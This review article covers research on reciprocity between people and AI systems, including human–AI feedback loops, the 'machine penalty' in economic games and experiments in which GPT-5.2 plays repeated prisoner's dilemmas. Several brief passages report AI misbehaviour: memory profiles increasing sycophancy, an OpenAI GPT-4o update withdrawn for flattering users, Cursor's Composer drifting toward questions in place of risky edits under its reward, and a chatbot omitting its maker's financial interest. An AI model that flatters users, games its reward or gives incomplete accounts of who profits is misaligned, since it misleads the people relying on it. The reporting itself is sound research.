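# Reciprocity between people and AI: whether repeated interaction sustains cooperation or creates dependence

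## How an AI's action and a person's response form a loop

Reciprocity means answering another's helpful or harmful act in kind. Biologists and economists have long studied it as a reason why individuals give something up to help others, since the favour may be returned later. People extend a version of it to machines. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, a review of how people and AI systems affect each other, trace this finding to research from the 1990s in which users applied norms of politeness and reciprocity to computers even though they knew they were dealing with machines.

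Unlike a desktop program from 1994, which behaved the same whether its user was polite or rude, a present-day AI assistant adjusts to what its user writes. It may also keep notes on her and be trained further on the reactions of people like her. Her response therefore affects what the system does next, forming a loop. Over many interactions, this loop may settle into cooperation that benefits her, leave her less able to manage without the system, or both.

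### The four steps

Suppose a tenant asks an AI assistant to correct the spelling in a letter to her landlord. The assistant does so and adds that the notice period in the letter does not match the one in her lease. She takes this as a kindness, or at least as competence. She thanks it, explains the history of the dispute, and reads the next draft less carefully than the last. Now that it has this history to work from, the assistant goes further in its next letter and proposes a settlement she had not asked for.

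The loop has four steps: the AI acts, the person interprets the act, the person responds, and the AI's next action changes. Interpretation is the easiest step to overlook. Another tenant might find the remark about the notice period meddlesome, narrow her instructions and check every line, and the assistant would then do less for her. The same first action can lead to different loops, depending on how the person interprets it.

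Of the tenant's three responses (patience, information, less checking), checking less is the riskiest, and it is common. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes a study by the AI company Anthropic of its own coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent carry out every action without asking in about 20% of sessions, and they give it more freedom as they gain experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so some of their checking probably continues in a different form.

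*Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) describes the same loop at the scale of a whole platform, where users' choices become data, the data train the AI, and the AI's suggestions influence the next choices. The paper deals mainly with recommender systems, the programs that pick videos, products and driving routes. It notes that the usual data record what users chose but not what the system had just shown them, and that outsiders do not know how often a company retrains its system. Most studies can therefore follow the influence in only one direction.

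### Three routes by which the AI's side changes

A person's response can reach the AI most quickly through the conversation itself. A language model produces each reply from the text it receives, so the tenant's account of her dispute can affect the next answer. The effect ends with the conversation unless something carries it over. Anwar and Georgalos (2026) built their experiment in *Playing Against the Machine* around this fact. They had 234 people play a repeated game for money, most of them against OpenAI's model GPT-5.2. Within each game, the model chose its moves based on everything both sides had done and, where the rules allowed chat, said. The experimenters reset the model at the start of each new game, but the participants remembered all seven games, so only the human side of the loop continued from one game to the next.

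Stored memory acts more slowly and lasts longer. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) describes how memory software extracts short notes from a conversation, retrieves the relevant ones when the same user returns, and inserts them into the text that the model reads. The tenant's remarks in March can thus alter a letter in June, though not necessarily for the better. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real chatbot use from 38 people, about 90 queries each. They then asked several models for personal advice with and without this material to test for sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. A memory profile of the user raised sycophancy by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and by 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini. The effect varied by model. Sycophancy in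 Llama 4 Scout changed with the raw conversations but not significantly with the profile, and GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either.

Later training is the third route, and its speed varies widely. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI reported five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the coding company Cursor turns users' reactions to its Composer model into a reward signal, adjusts the model and releases the new version as often as every five hours.

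Through conversation history and stored memory, the tenant's own conduct shapes the replies she receives. Training works at a different pace, and it also pools her reactions with those of many strangers and changes the system for all of them. If her patience improves the model, most of the benefit goes to other people, and their patience or impatience affects the replies she receives. Reciprocity between two people has no close counterpart to this.

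### Responding and feeling obliged

"Reciprocity" can mean a contingent response, where what I do depends on what you did, or a felt obligation, where I return your favour because I would think badly of myself if I did not. The mathematical theory of reciprocity requires only the contingent response. Rossetti and Hilbe (2023), in *Direct reciprocity among humans*, note that its models leave out individuals' emotions and values and are used to find which rules of conduct allow stable cooperation in a given environment. By that standard, an AI reciprocates whenever its conduct depends in the right way on its partner's, regardless of what, if anything, it feels.

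People who respond to another person's cooperation usually also feel obliged to return it. Yasseri and colleagues argue that a person may expect cooperation from an AI, and respond to it, while feeling little duty to return it. They base this partly on an experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019), who told participants, truly or falsely, whether their partner was a human or a bot. Bots were better than humans at eliciting cooperation, but lost this advantage when participants learned that their partner was a bot. This suggests that participants responded to what they believed their partner was, as well as to how it behaved.

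That inference has a gap, because the label might change how people expect a bot to behave rather than what they think they owe it. Someone who expects a bot to turn on her has reason not to cooperate, whether or not she feels obliged to. Single-round games help separate the two explanations because no later favour is at stake. Anwar and Georgalos cite a study of such games by Karpus and colleagues (2021), whose participants expected an AI to be as cooperative as a human, yet cooperated with it less and felt less guilt about exploiting it. This fits a missing sense of obligation better than an expectation that the AI would not cooperate. Researchers call the resulting shortfall in cooperation the machine penalty. A weak sense of obligation need not prevent cooperation where both sides expect to meet again.

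### Two games and three strategies

Most of the experiments use one of two simple games. In the prisoner's dilemma two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or to defect. Anwar and Georgalos used these payoffs, in points that they later exchanged for money:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 30 each | you 0, partner 37 |
| **You defect** | you 37, partner 0 | 17 each |

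A player gets more by defecting whatever the partner does, 37 instead of 30 if the partner cooperates and 17 instead of 0 if the partner defects. But if both players reason this way, each gets 17 instead of the 30 they would each get by cooperating.

Repetition changes the players' incentives. Suppose that after every round there is a fixed probability δ, called the continuation probability, that another round follows. Anwar and Georgalos set δ at 0.8, which gives five rounds on average. A player who defects against a cooperator now gains 7 points immediately but may lose 13 points in every later round if the partner stops cooperating. When δ is high enough, steady cooperation is in both players' interest. But mutual defection is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, and which of the two a pair reaches depends largely on what each player expects of the other.

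In the trust game, the players move in turn, and the first takes a risk that pays off only if the second returns the favour. In a common version, the first player sends some of her money to the second, the experimenter triples it, and the second player decides how much, if any, to send back. The tenant takes this kind of risk when she tells the assistant something private in the hope of better advice.

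A strategy is a plan for the whole repeated game. Three of them recur throughout the research:

- Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move.
- Grim trigger cooperates until the partner defects once and then defects for good.
- Unconditional cooperation cooperates in every round whatever the partner does.

As long as both players cooperate, these three plans produce the same moves. Rossetti and Hilbe stress that researchers therefore cannot tell from a perfect record of cooperation whether a player is generous or ready to retaliate. The difference appears only after a defection, which may be accidental.

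AI systems' moves can be described in the same terms. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), OpenAI's GPT-4 played with a partner that defected once and then cooperated in every later round. GPT-4 never cooperated with it again, which is grim trigger or very close to it. Three years later, Anwar and Georgalos found that tit-for-tat, a milder strategy, best described GPT-5.2's play in every version of their experiment, although GPT-5.2 punished defections for longer than the human players did.

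### Trust, reliance, overreliance and dependence

Trust is an attitude, such as the tenant's belief that the assistant knows tenancy law, while reliance is a behaviour, such as sending the letter it wrote. Yasseri and colleagues stress the difference because either can occur without the other. A user may trust a system but decline its advice on one task, and an employee may follow a system he distrusts because office procedure requires it. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for observing what people do.

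Trust is best judged by how well it matches the system's reliability on the task at hand, which researchers call trust calibration. If an assistant is excellent at spelling but unsafe to rely on for statutes, a tenant with well-calibrated trust will rely on it only for spelling.

Overreliance means acting on an AI's output where it is wrong and the person could have known or checked. For example, a tenant overrelies on an assistant if it cites a repealed rule and he sends a letter based on that rule, when one search would have found the current text. By this definition, a traveller who follows correct directions is not overrelying on them, even if he never checks them. One trip can't show whether he was lucky or right to trust them. People can also make the opposite mistake. Yasseri and colleagues discuss "algorithm aversion", in which people see a system make a few errors and then discount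 even its good advice.

A person is dependent on an AI if she does or feels worse without it than she did before she started using it, or if she finds it hard to stop. After a year of having the assistant write her letters, the tenant takes longer to write a simple complaint than she used to, and she puts it off when the service is down. Losing a useful tool slows almost anyone down, so that alone is no sign of dependence. A cyclist who loses his bicycle travels more slowly, but it would be a sign of dependence if he also walked worse than he did before he learned to ride. A person can become dependent on a system that is always right, and can overrely on a faulty one for an afternoon without doing any worse the next day.

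### Three meanings of "stable"

Researchers call a pattern of cooperation stable in at least three senses, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

In game theory, a pattern is stable when neither side gains by deviating from it alone. This is called a Nash equilibrium. A language model has no use for points, so it "gains" only in the sense that its instructions may tell it to collect them or its training may have rewarded conduct that earned them.

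In the study of dynamic systems, a pattern is stable when small errors die out. The three strategies show how much this differs from stability in game theory. Suppose two players are cooperating and one defects by mistake. If both cooperate unconditionally, they return to 30 points each in the next round. If both play tit-for-tat, they take turns retaliating, so each alternates between 37 points and 0, an average of 18.5 per round. If both play grim trigger, they are defecting permanently within two rounds, at 17 points each. But unconditional cooperation is not stable in the game theorist's sense, because either player could get 37 points every round by defecting. Grim trigger is, as long as the game is likely enough to continue.

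A loop that runs through training can also fail the error test. Composer's reward depended partly on its edits to users' code, and asking a clarifying question carried no penalty. Jackson and colleagues found that training had begun to favour questions wherever an edit was risky. Nothing in the reward countered this, so the share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply. The company noticed the drift through monitoring and changed the reward.

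In the third sense, a loop is "stable" if its result stays good for the person. The other two senses don't imply this. In the table of payoffs, two players who always defect can't gain by changing alone, and an accidental act of cooperation disappears after one round, yet both stay at 17 when they could have 30. A pleasant loop can have the same structure. Suppose the tenant rewards every draft that tells her she is in the right, and the assistant supplies more of them. When it occasionally writes a blunt draft, she is displeased, and the next one is soothing again. Neither side has a reason to stop and disturbances correct themselves, but her position in the dispute gets worse with each letter.

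Pedreschi and colleagues hypothesize that the feedback loop might curtail human well-being across whole societies. OpenAI encountered a version of this problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too sycophantic, even though trial users had liked the update. The users' approval was part of the loop, so it was a poor way to detect the fault. Detecting such a fault requires a measure from outside the loop, such as whether the advice was sound or how the person fares without the assistant.

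## Whether people return an AI's cooperation

### Favours for a desktop computer

Fogg and Nass (1997), in *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, found that people worked harder for a desktop computer that had helped them. They gave 76 people two seemingly unrelated tasks. In the first, a computer appeared to search the web for information the person needed and returned either very useful or mediocre results. In the second, the person chose how many colour comparisons to make on the screen, supposedly to help a computer build a palette that matched human eyesight. Half the people did the second task on the computer that had run their search, and the other half used a different but identical machine.

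Among people who had received good help, those who stayed at the same computer made 11.0 comparisons on average and those who moved made 5.9. Those who stayed also spent longer on the task (104 seconds against 60), made fewer mistakes and reported feeling happier. Both groups had received the same help, so its quality can't explain the difference. Among people whose computer had been unhelpful, those who stayed made more mistakes when helping it than those who moved made when helping a different one.

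Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, attributed such results to habit. They argued that people learn rules like politeness and returning favours so thoroughly that they apply them to computers without thinking. They rejected the alternative explanations that users see the computer as human or treat it socially on purpose. The wider theory is called Computers Are Social Actors (CASA).

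A mindless habit might fade once computers become familiar, and later researchers have had less success finding it. Gerritsen, Gagnon and colleagues (2012), in *I'd Like to Introduce You to My Desktop*, repeated part of the reciprocity experiment with students in Utah. A computer advised each student on surviving a plane crash in the desert. The helpful version appeared to search 647 database entries and returned relevant facts, while the unhelpful version appeared to search 89 and returned trivia, such as the poor sales of early flashlights. The students then did about as many colour rankings for the helpful computer as for the unhelpful one. However, the test was weak because the analysis covered only 54 people, after the researchers excluded seven who did far more favours than the rest, and because nobody switched machines, which was the comparison behind Fogg and Nass's result.

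Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, directly replicated a related experiment on politeness. In the original, people rated a computer more favorably when that same computer asked for the rating than when another computer or a paper form did. Heyselaar found no such effect and argued that it may occur only with technology that is still new to its users, in which case it could disappear for chatbots and robot tutors within a generation. The results of *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* fit that idea, showing no effect in adults aged 18 to 29 but an effect in people aged about 43 to 51. Because politeness is not reciprocity, neither finding settles whether people would still do extra work for a computer that had helped them.

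People also reciprocate when taking advice from each other. Mahmoodi and colleagues (2018), in *Reciprocity of social influence*, found that people gave more weight to a partner's judgement when the partner had been influenced by theirs. Zonca and colleagues (2021), in *The role of reciprocity in human-robot social influence*, found no such increase when the partner was a robot or a computer. Their participants relied mainly on how competent the machine seemed, which is arguably the better reason to take advice.

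### Distrust or exploitation

Comparing colours for a minute is a small favour. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when returning a favour costs money. Nearly 2,000 people took part in their nine experiments. Each played a single round with either an anonymous human or an AI agent that copied the way humans play. The researchers wanted to know whether the machine penalty comes from distrust or from a readiness to exploit an AI that people expect to cooperate.

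In their version of the trust game, the first player can end the game at once, with 30 points for each side, or leave the outcome to the second player. The second player chooses between 70 points each and 100 points for herself with none for the first player. Each point was worth two cents. The researchers also asked people what they expected the other side to do.

| Game and role | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected the AI to cooperate | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with the AI |
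|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 56% | 55% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust, second player | 79% | 83% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 59% | 52% | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 67% | 70% | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 78% | 79% | 86% | 80% |

None of the differences in expectation was statistically significant. The clearest evidence against distrust as an explanation for lower cooperation with AI comes from second players in the trust game, who face no uncertainty because their partner has already cooperated. Their cooperation rate was 75% with a human and 34% with the AI. First players, who had to take a risk, did so as readily with the AI as with a human.

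In the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, both players choose at the same time, so distrust could affect their choices, but in opposite ways. In Chicken, mutual defection is the worst result for both players, at 0 points each, while a player who cooperates with a defector still gets 20. Someone who expects the AI to defect should therefore defect in the prisoner's dilemma but cooperate in Chicken. People cooperated less with the AI than with a human in both games. Even among those who expected their partner to cooperate, 71% cooperated with a human and 54% with the AI in the prisoner's dilemma, compared with 73% and 57% in Chicken.

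Stag Hunt let Karpus and colleagues check whether people defect against AI just to beat it. In this game, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 50 points instead of 100 but finishes ahead of her partner, who gets nothing. Few people defected, and the difference between human and AI partners was not significant. Among players who predicted that their partner would cooperate, 98% cooperated with humans and 91% with the AI. This difference was significant, and Karpus and colleagues attribute it to players' lower confidence in their predictions about the AI. Overall, people held back from cooperating with the AI mainly when defecting earned them more money.

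Four of the nine experiments repeated the trust game and Chicken with different descriptions of the AI. Half of the participants learned that it earned money for an institution it represented, and the rest learned nothing about how it reasoned. Exploitation persisted in the trust game, but more people cooperated in Chicken than before, so the trust game result is more robust. The researchers offer several reasons for the change in Chicken, including weaker exploitation and general caution during the COVID-19 pandemic.

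### The Reciprocity game and guilt

The trust game still leaves the second player an excuse. Her partner hoped to turn 30 points into 70, so his cooperation may have been self-interest and she may feel that she owes him nothing for it. Karpus and colleagues designed a game of Reciprocity to remove the excuse. It has up to three decisions:

1. The participant either ends the game or passes the move to her partner.
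2. The partner either stops or passes the move back. Passing it back can never earn him more than stopping would, and it may leave him with nothing.
3. The participant either splits four stars equally, two each, or keeps all four. A star was worth 50 cents.

A partner who passes the move back takes a risk to do the other player a favour, and both players know it. Nine in ten participants began by passing the move to the AI, slightly more than did so with a human, which suggests they expected it to be kind. At the last decision, 43% split the stars with a human and 22% with the AI. Only about 50 people in each group got that far, so the percentages are imprecise, but the difference is in the same direction as in the trust game.

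The researchers then asked people how they felt about the outcome. Those who had kept all four stars felt much less guilty if their partner was an AI. People answered after making their choice, so their answers can't show that a lack of guilt caused the exploitation. They may also talk themselves out of guilt once they have the money.

Karpus and colleagues suggest that this happens because people see a human's cooperation as a sacrifice, since the person could have given in to temptation, and an AI's as the output of its programming. On this view, the AI gave nothing up, so there is no sacrifice to return. Ordinary prejudice against outsiders does not seem to explain the pattern. In experiments with human groups, people cooperate less with outsiders largely because they expect less from them, but here expectations were equal. *Reputation-based reciprocity in human–bot and human–human networks*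 (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) found a similar problem with rewarding those who help others. People usually help those known for helping others, but this worked less well once participants knew that some members of their network were bots. Harrell and Traeger attribute the loss to a belief that bots do not deserve help as humans do.

Karpus and colleagues warn that people may find it easier to exploit an AI if they count on its benevolence. If so, reassuring the public that an AI will always be kind could backfire. The researchers add that a machine that learned from such encounters might predict less cooperation from people and cooperate less itself.

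### Japan and the United States

All nine of those experiments recruited participants through an American online labour market. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, translated the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma into Japanese and ran them with 600 people in Japan. They compared the results with those of the 604 Americans who had played the same games in the earlier study. People in Japan cooperated with the AI as much as with humans. They also felt the same about exploiting either, whereas the Americans felt bad only about exploiting humans.

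Before the study, the researchers registered a prediction that people in Japan would exploit the AI too, though perhaps less. Instead, people in Japan cooperated with the AI as much as with a person. A general fondness for machines is a doubtful explanation, although some writers link Japanese attitudes to Buddhist and animist ideas that objects can have souls. A review of some 50 studies found that people in Japan and Korea view robots less positively than people in several Western countries do. The comparison between countries does strengthen the connection with guilt, because people in Japan also felt as bad about exploiting an AI as about exploiting a person. Two countries are too few to establish a cause, but the result is evidence against treating people's lower cooperation with machines as a fixed feature of human psychology.

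### Who receives the machine's earnings

A machine has no use for money, so taking its share may seem harmless unless there is a person behind it. Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, asked whether users respond to the computer itself or to a programmer they imagine behind it. von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, reviewed the instructions of 160 experiments on cooperation with machines and found that 132 did not tell participants what happened to the machine's earnings.

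They then ran their own experiment with 1,198 people, of whom 899 made decisions. The partner was either a human or a machine. Depending on the group, the machine's earnings went to its programmer, to an uninvolved participant, to the machine itself or to no one, and one further group was told nothing about the earnings. Participants repeatedly chose between a split that favoured themselves and one that was better for the partner. In one version the partner was passive. In the other, the partner first decided whether to let the participant choose. Letting them choose could be kind or unkind, depending on what the alternative would have paid.

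People chose the generous split 30% of the time with a human, about 24% with a machine that earned for a person, 13% when the machine kept its earnings and 9% when nobody received them. To separate generosity from reciprocity, the researchers estimated how much weight participants gave to the partner's earnings. In their model, a person values an outcome at

(1 − w) × own earnings + w × partner's earnings,

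where w depends on the situation. With a human partner, w was 0.35 when the participant was ahead, and it rose by 0.13 after a kind move. By these estimates, a participant who is ahead would give up about 53p to raise a human partner's earnings by £1, and about 92p if the partner had just been kind. The effect of a kind move was much the same when a machine earned money for a person. It disappeared when no person benefited or when participants had no information.

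This is weaker evidence of reciprocity than it appears, because w also rose by 0.10 after an unkind move by a human. Only the remaining 0.03 depended on how the partner had behaved. Von Schenk and colleagues read the rise after unkind moves as a sign of general goodwill, and most of the rise after kind moves could be the same thing. If so, they found little reciprocity even between humans. A human beneficiary clearly does restore regard for the partner's earnings, which is unsurprising because money given to a machine that passes it to nobody is wasted.

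Afterwards, 42% of the players who had no information about who received the machine's money wrote that nobody did, compared with 18% of people who only read the same instructions and had nothing to gain from the answer. The players seem to have settled on the belief that excused them. Users of commercial chatbots can form similarly convenient beliefs about who gets their money. Von Schenk and colleagues asked two chatbots whether to buy the paid version. Replika, a companion chatbot, encouraged the purchase and indicated that it would benefit personally. ChatGPT replied that it would not benefit personally and did not mention that OpenAI would earn money.

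A bargaining experiment in Osaka appears to confirm the importance of a human beneficiary. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had 78 students divide 100 points over ten rounds, either with each other or with OpenAI's model GPT-5.4. One side proposed a split, and the other could accept it or reject it and make a counter-offer, up to a limit of three offers. For the player who answered the opening offer, points agreed at the second stage were worth only 40% of their face value. GPT-5.4 almost always opened by offering 40 points, so a student who refused could get no more than that at the next stage, even if she claimed everything. Refusing was therefore mostly a way to punish the proposer while giving up points herself.

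Students accepted 85.3% of unfair opening offers (those below 50) from humans and 86.0% of those from the AI. When the AI's earnings could go to another participant, they accepted 97.6%. Fu and colleagues conclude that students held back from punishing the AI because another person would have lost money. But they had deliberately not told the students that another person's pay was at stake. The students knew only that their own payment might depend on the AI agent's earnings. A student who thought this meant the AI she was playing against had a selfish reason to accept, since a deal would then pay her whether her payment depended on her own earnings or the AI's. With 26 people in each condition, the study can't show whether students accepted out of concern for someone else or out of self-interest. Accepting a poor offer also shows only that a student chose not to retaliate, not that she would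 return a favour.

The students made lower opening offers to the AI than to other students, averaging 38.2 points against 41.7. The average offer to the AI was almost the same, at 38.3, when a human might benefit. This seems to conflict with the equal treatment that Karpus, Shirai and colleagues found in Japan, but the two measures differ. An opening offer is partly a guess at what the other side will accept, so a student could offer an AI less without caring less about it.

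### Whether the results conflict

Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting the machine*, compared human partners with an artificial agent that acted as a human would and on a human's behalf. In single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, people cooperated equally with both. When the game repeated, they cooperated less with the agent, and more of them exploited it by defecting while expecting it to cooperate, even though a human stood to lose. This seems to contradict von Schenk and colleagues, but both findings can be true because the two teams compared different groups.

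| Study and measure | Human partner | Machine earning for a person | Machine earning for no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| von Schenk and colleagues, generous choices | 30% | about 24% | 9% to 13% |
| Fu and colleagues, unfair offers accepted | 85.3% | 97.6% | 86.0% |
| Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues, cooperation in single rounds | baseline | no difference from baseline | no such group |

For their main finding, von Schenk and colleagues compared a machine that earns for a person with one that does not, while Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues compared a human with a machine that earns for a person. People can be more generous to a machine when it earns for someone, yet still less generous than they would be to a human, as von Schenk and colleagues' figures show. *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026) describes similar research in which an AI made decisions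 for people. Those people's partners showed less trust, fairness and cooperation when they knew about the AI, but behaved normally when they were unsure whether one was involved.

The equal cooperation in single rounds is harder to reconcile with Karpus and colleagues, who found a gap of 13 percentage points in the same game. The results may differ because the agent had a human beneficiary, but Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues didn't test an agent without one, so their design can't confirm this. Chance may also explain the difference, since the 13-point gap came from about 100 people in each group and only narrowly passed a one-sided significance test. The drop among second players in the trust game was three times as large and is stronger evidence that people exploit machines.

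### What one-off games leave out

Critics can reply that a single round, though useful for telling distrust from exploitation, removes the repeated interaction that gives people a reason to reciprocate, whereas a user deals with the same assistant for months.

The trust game shows how much this could matter. Suppose the second player keeps all 100 points and her partner never trusts her again. She gains 30 points once and then gets 30 instead of 70 in every later round. If the game continues each time with probability δ, sharing pays at least as well as keeping when

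70 / (1 − δ) ≥ 100 + 30δ / (1 − δ),

which holds once δ reaches 3/7, or about 0.43. A player who felt no guilt at all towards a machine would still have reason to share with it, provided that it stopped cooperating with people who took advantage.

One-off games are therefore useful for testing whether people feel obliged to an AI, but they poorly predict how people will treat one they use every day. Anwar and Georgalos found that cooperation with GPT-5.2 in repeated games was high and at first comparable to cooperation between humans. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) reports that, in games with communication, language-model agents could close the gap between how much people cooperate with machines and with other humans. Yet in Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues' experiment, the gap appeared only once the game was repeated, so repetition alone does not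 ensure that people cooperate with a machine as much as with a human. Their games had a fixed number of rounds, which weakens the incentive to cooperate because defecting in the last round puts no future cooperation at risk.

In Karpus and colleagues' experiments, people were more likely to give selfish reasons for cooperating with an AI than for cooperating with a human. Where people cooperate mainly out of self-interest, cooperation should be weakest in encounters that won't be repeated. Karpus and colleagues give the example of a driver who must decide whether to let a driverless car with no passengers join the traffic. She will probably never meet that car again, and there is nobody inside to give her an angry look. If its manufacturer later trains the whole fleet on such encounters, her refusal will mostly affect other drivers, so she still has no selfish reason to let the car in.

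## Cooperation over repeated rounds

Drivers who meet the same car every morning have a selfish reason to let it in that they wouldn't have with a car they will never see again. The strength of that reason depends on the payoffs and the chance of another meeting. In a game with known payoffs, it can be calculated.

### When cooperation pays

Economists label the four payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma T, R, P and S. In the version Anwar and Georgalos used, a player earned 37 points for defecting against a cooperator (T, the temptation payoff), 30 for mutual cooperation (R, the reward), 17 for mutual defection (P, the punishment) and 0 for cooperating with a defector (S, the "sucker's payoff").

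Suppose a player knows that her partner plays grim trigger. A game that continues with probability δ lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, and cooperating throughout therefore earns her R/(1 − δ). If she defects at once, she gets T in that round and P in every later round, of which there are δ/(1 − δ) on average. Cooperating is at least as good if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP. Collecting the terms in δ then gives

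δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 7/20 = 0.35.

Waiting a few rounds before defecting doesn't help her, because she faces the same comparison in every round. At the experiment's δ of 0.8, cooperation earns 150 points on average and immediate defection earns 105.

This threshold leaves out S, the cost of cooperating with someone who defects, because it assumes that she knows what her partner will do. Usually she doesn't. Suppose she thinks he plays either grim trigger or constant defection, and chooses between the same two plans herself. Her average total in each case, with the value at δ = 0.8, is:

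| | Partner plays grim trigger | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **She plays grim trigger** | R/(1 − δ) = 150 | S + δP/(1 − δ) = 68 |
| **She always defects** | T + δP/(1 − δ) = 105 | P/(1 − δ) = 85 |

If she considers both kinds of partner equally likely, grim trigger is the better plan when the first row adds up to at least as much as the second. The term δP/(1 − δ) occurs in both rows and cancels, leaving

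R/(1 − δ) + S ≥ T + P/(1 − δ).

Multiplying by 1 − δ and rearranging gives R − P ≥ (1 − δ)(T − S), and therefore

δ ≥ (T + P − R − S)/(T − S) = 24/37 ≈ 0.65.

Economists call cooperation above this second threshold risk-dominant, meaning it is the safer choice for a player who has no idea which kind of partner she has. Between 0.35 and 0.65, two players can sustain cooperation if they already expect it of each other, but a player who thinks either kind of partner is equally likely does better to defect.

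The same table shows how confident she needs to be at δ = 0.8. If p is the chance that her partner plays grim trigger, she should cooperate when

150p + 68(1 − p) ≥ 105p + 85(1 − p).

This simplifies to 45p ≥ 17(1 − p), or p ≥ 17/62, about 27%. She stands to gain 45 points if he is a cooperator and to lose 17 if he isn't, so cooperating can be worthwhile even when he probably isn't one. The longer the relationship is likely to last, the less confident she needs to be, and with δ at 0.9 the threshold drops to about 13%.

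Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024), in *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*, tested the second threshold with 1,847 people recruited online. With the payoffs they used, the two thresholds were 0.375 and 0.583, and they ran games with δ at 0.4, 0.55 and 0.85. Cooperation was therefore possible in equilibrium at all three values, but it was the safer choice only at 0.85. Pairs of people cooperated more as δ rose, although many cooperated even at 0.4. The researchers also trained an algorithm to maximize its earnings against imitations of those human players. It learned to open with cooperation only when δ was above 0.583, exactly as the second threshold predicts.

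Many people do not follow the incentives these thresholds describe. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) told people that they faced a computer programmed to play grim trigger, to remove any doubt about the partner. Only 1% to 3% chose as a rational player would in every round, and only 3% to 8% did so at least 95% of the time.

### A chatbot that announces its rule

Anwar and Georgalos's game uses δ = 0.8, which is well above both thresholds. The October 2026 revision of their paper compares four groups, with 234 people in total. Three groups played GPT-5.2, one without chat, one with a chat before each game, and one with a chat before every round. The fourth group played with another human and chatted before every round. Each person played seven games, for a total of 30 rounds.

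| Partner and chat | First round of each game | All rounds | Last three games |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 57.7% | 48.9% | 54.8% |
| AI, one chat before play | 91.5% | 84.1% | 84.0% |
| AI, chat every round | 88.9% | 84.7% | 82.9% |
| Human, chat every round | 82.8% | 76.3% | 80.0% |

A single conversation raised cooperation by 35 points, and further conversations added less than one point. People who chatted every round cooperated about 8 points more with the AI than with a human. That gap was borderline significant (p = 0.051) and shrank to 3 points in the last three games, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The safest reading is that people who could talk to the AI cooperated with it about as much as with each other.

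The groups differed in more than their partners. Both groups that chatted with the AI played in Lancaster, while the no-chat group and the human pairs played in Birmingham. Among those who chatted every round, people had 120 seconds for each chat with the AI but only 40 with a human. Either difference could explain an 8-point gap in cooperation, but neither is likely to explain a 35-point gap, since people in Birmingham were not generally unwilling to cooperate. The human pairs there cooperated at 76%.

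GPT-5.2 opened almost every game by cooperating, and when cooperation broke down, the human had nearly always defected first. In games without chat, GPT-5.2 usually retaliated, so a person who defected throughout could expect about 105 points a game instead of 150. People may have defected because they wrongly believed that GPT-5.2 would defect whatever they did, or that it would cooperate whatever they did. Either belief makes defecting the better choice, and if the second were true, defecting would earn 37 points a round.

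Chat may correct both mistakes. In the conversations before play, 98% of GPT-5.2's contributions contained an identifiable rule for the game, and about half of them stated tit-for-tat. Only 21% of the human contributions contained any rule. A person who has just read that the AI will cooperate as long as she does, and will defect if she defects, has good reason to put p well above 27%. But Anwar and Georgalos did not ask people what they expected of the AI, so this explanation of why chat worked is a conjecture.

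They also report that speakers kept nearly all their promises to cooperate but carried out only about half of their threats to punish, and they connect the kept promises with earlier evidence that people feel bound by what they have said. We can learn little about people from the threats, because by the study's counts GPT-5.2 made all but about 14 of the 558 threats in the group that chatted every round. So it was mostly the model that announced a punishment after a defection and then cooperated anyway, although some of these messages may have been warnings about the following round.

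The small effect of further chats should also be interpreted cautiously. Anwar and Georgalos took their payoffs and δ from Dvorak and Fehrler's (2024) experiment with human pairs, in which chatting every round raised cooperation by 11 points over a single chat. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that human partners use later chats to restore cooperation after a defection, and that there is little need for this with an AI that rarely defects first. But in Dvorak and Fehrler's game, a player's move registered as its opposite one time in ten, so players had misunderstandings to clear up. Anwar and Georgalos's game had no such noise, whether the partner was a human or an AI. Neither experiment included human pairs who played without noise after a single chat, which would be needed to separate the two explanations.

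### Why the March version reached a different conclusion

Anwar and Georgalos first published their results in March 2026, from 126 people who had all chatted with the AI. They had no human pairs, so they used Dvorak and Fehrler's data for comparison. In the last three games, the human pairs cooperated 94% of the time after a single chat and 99% when they chatted every round, while cooperation with the AI stayed at about 82%. In the March version, they concluded that people cooperate with an AI at high rates but never come to trust it as they trust each other, and that they protect themselves with plans for punishment.

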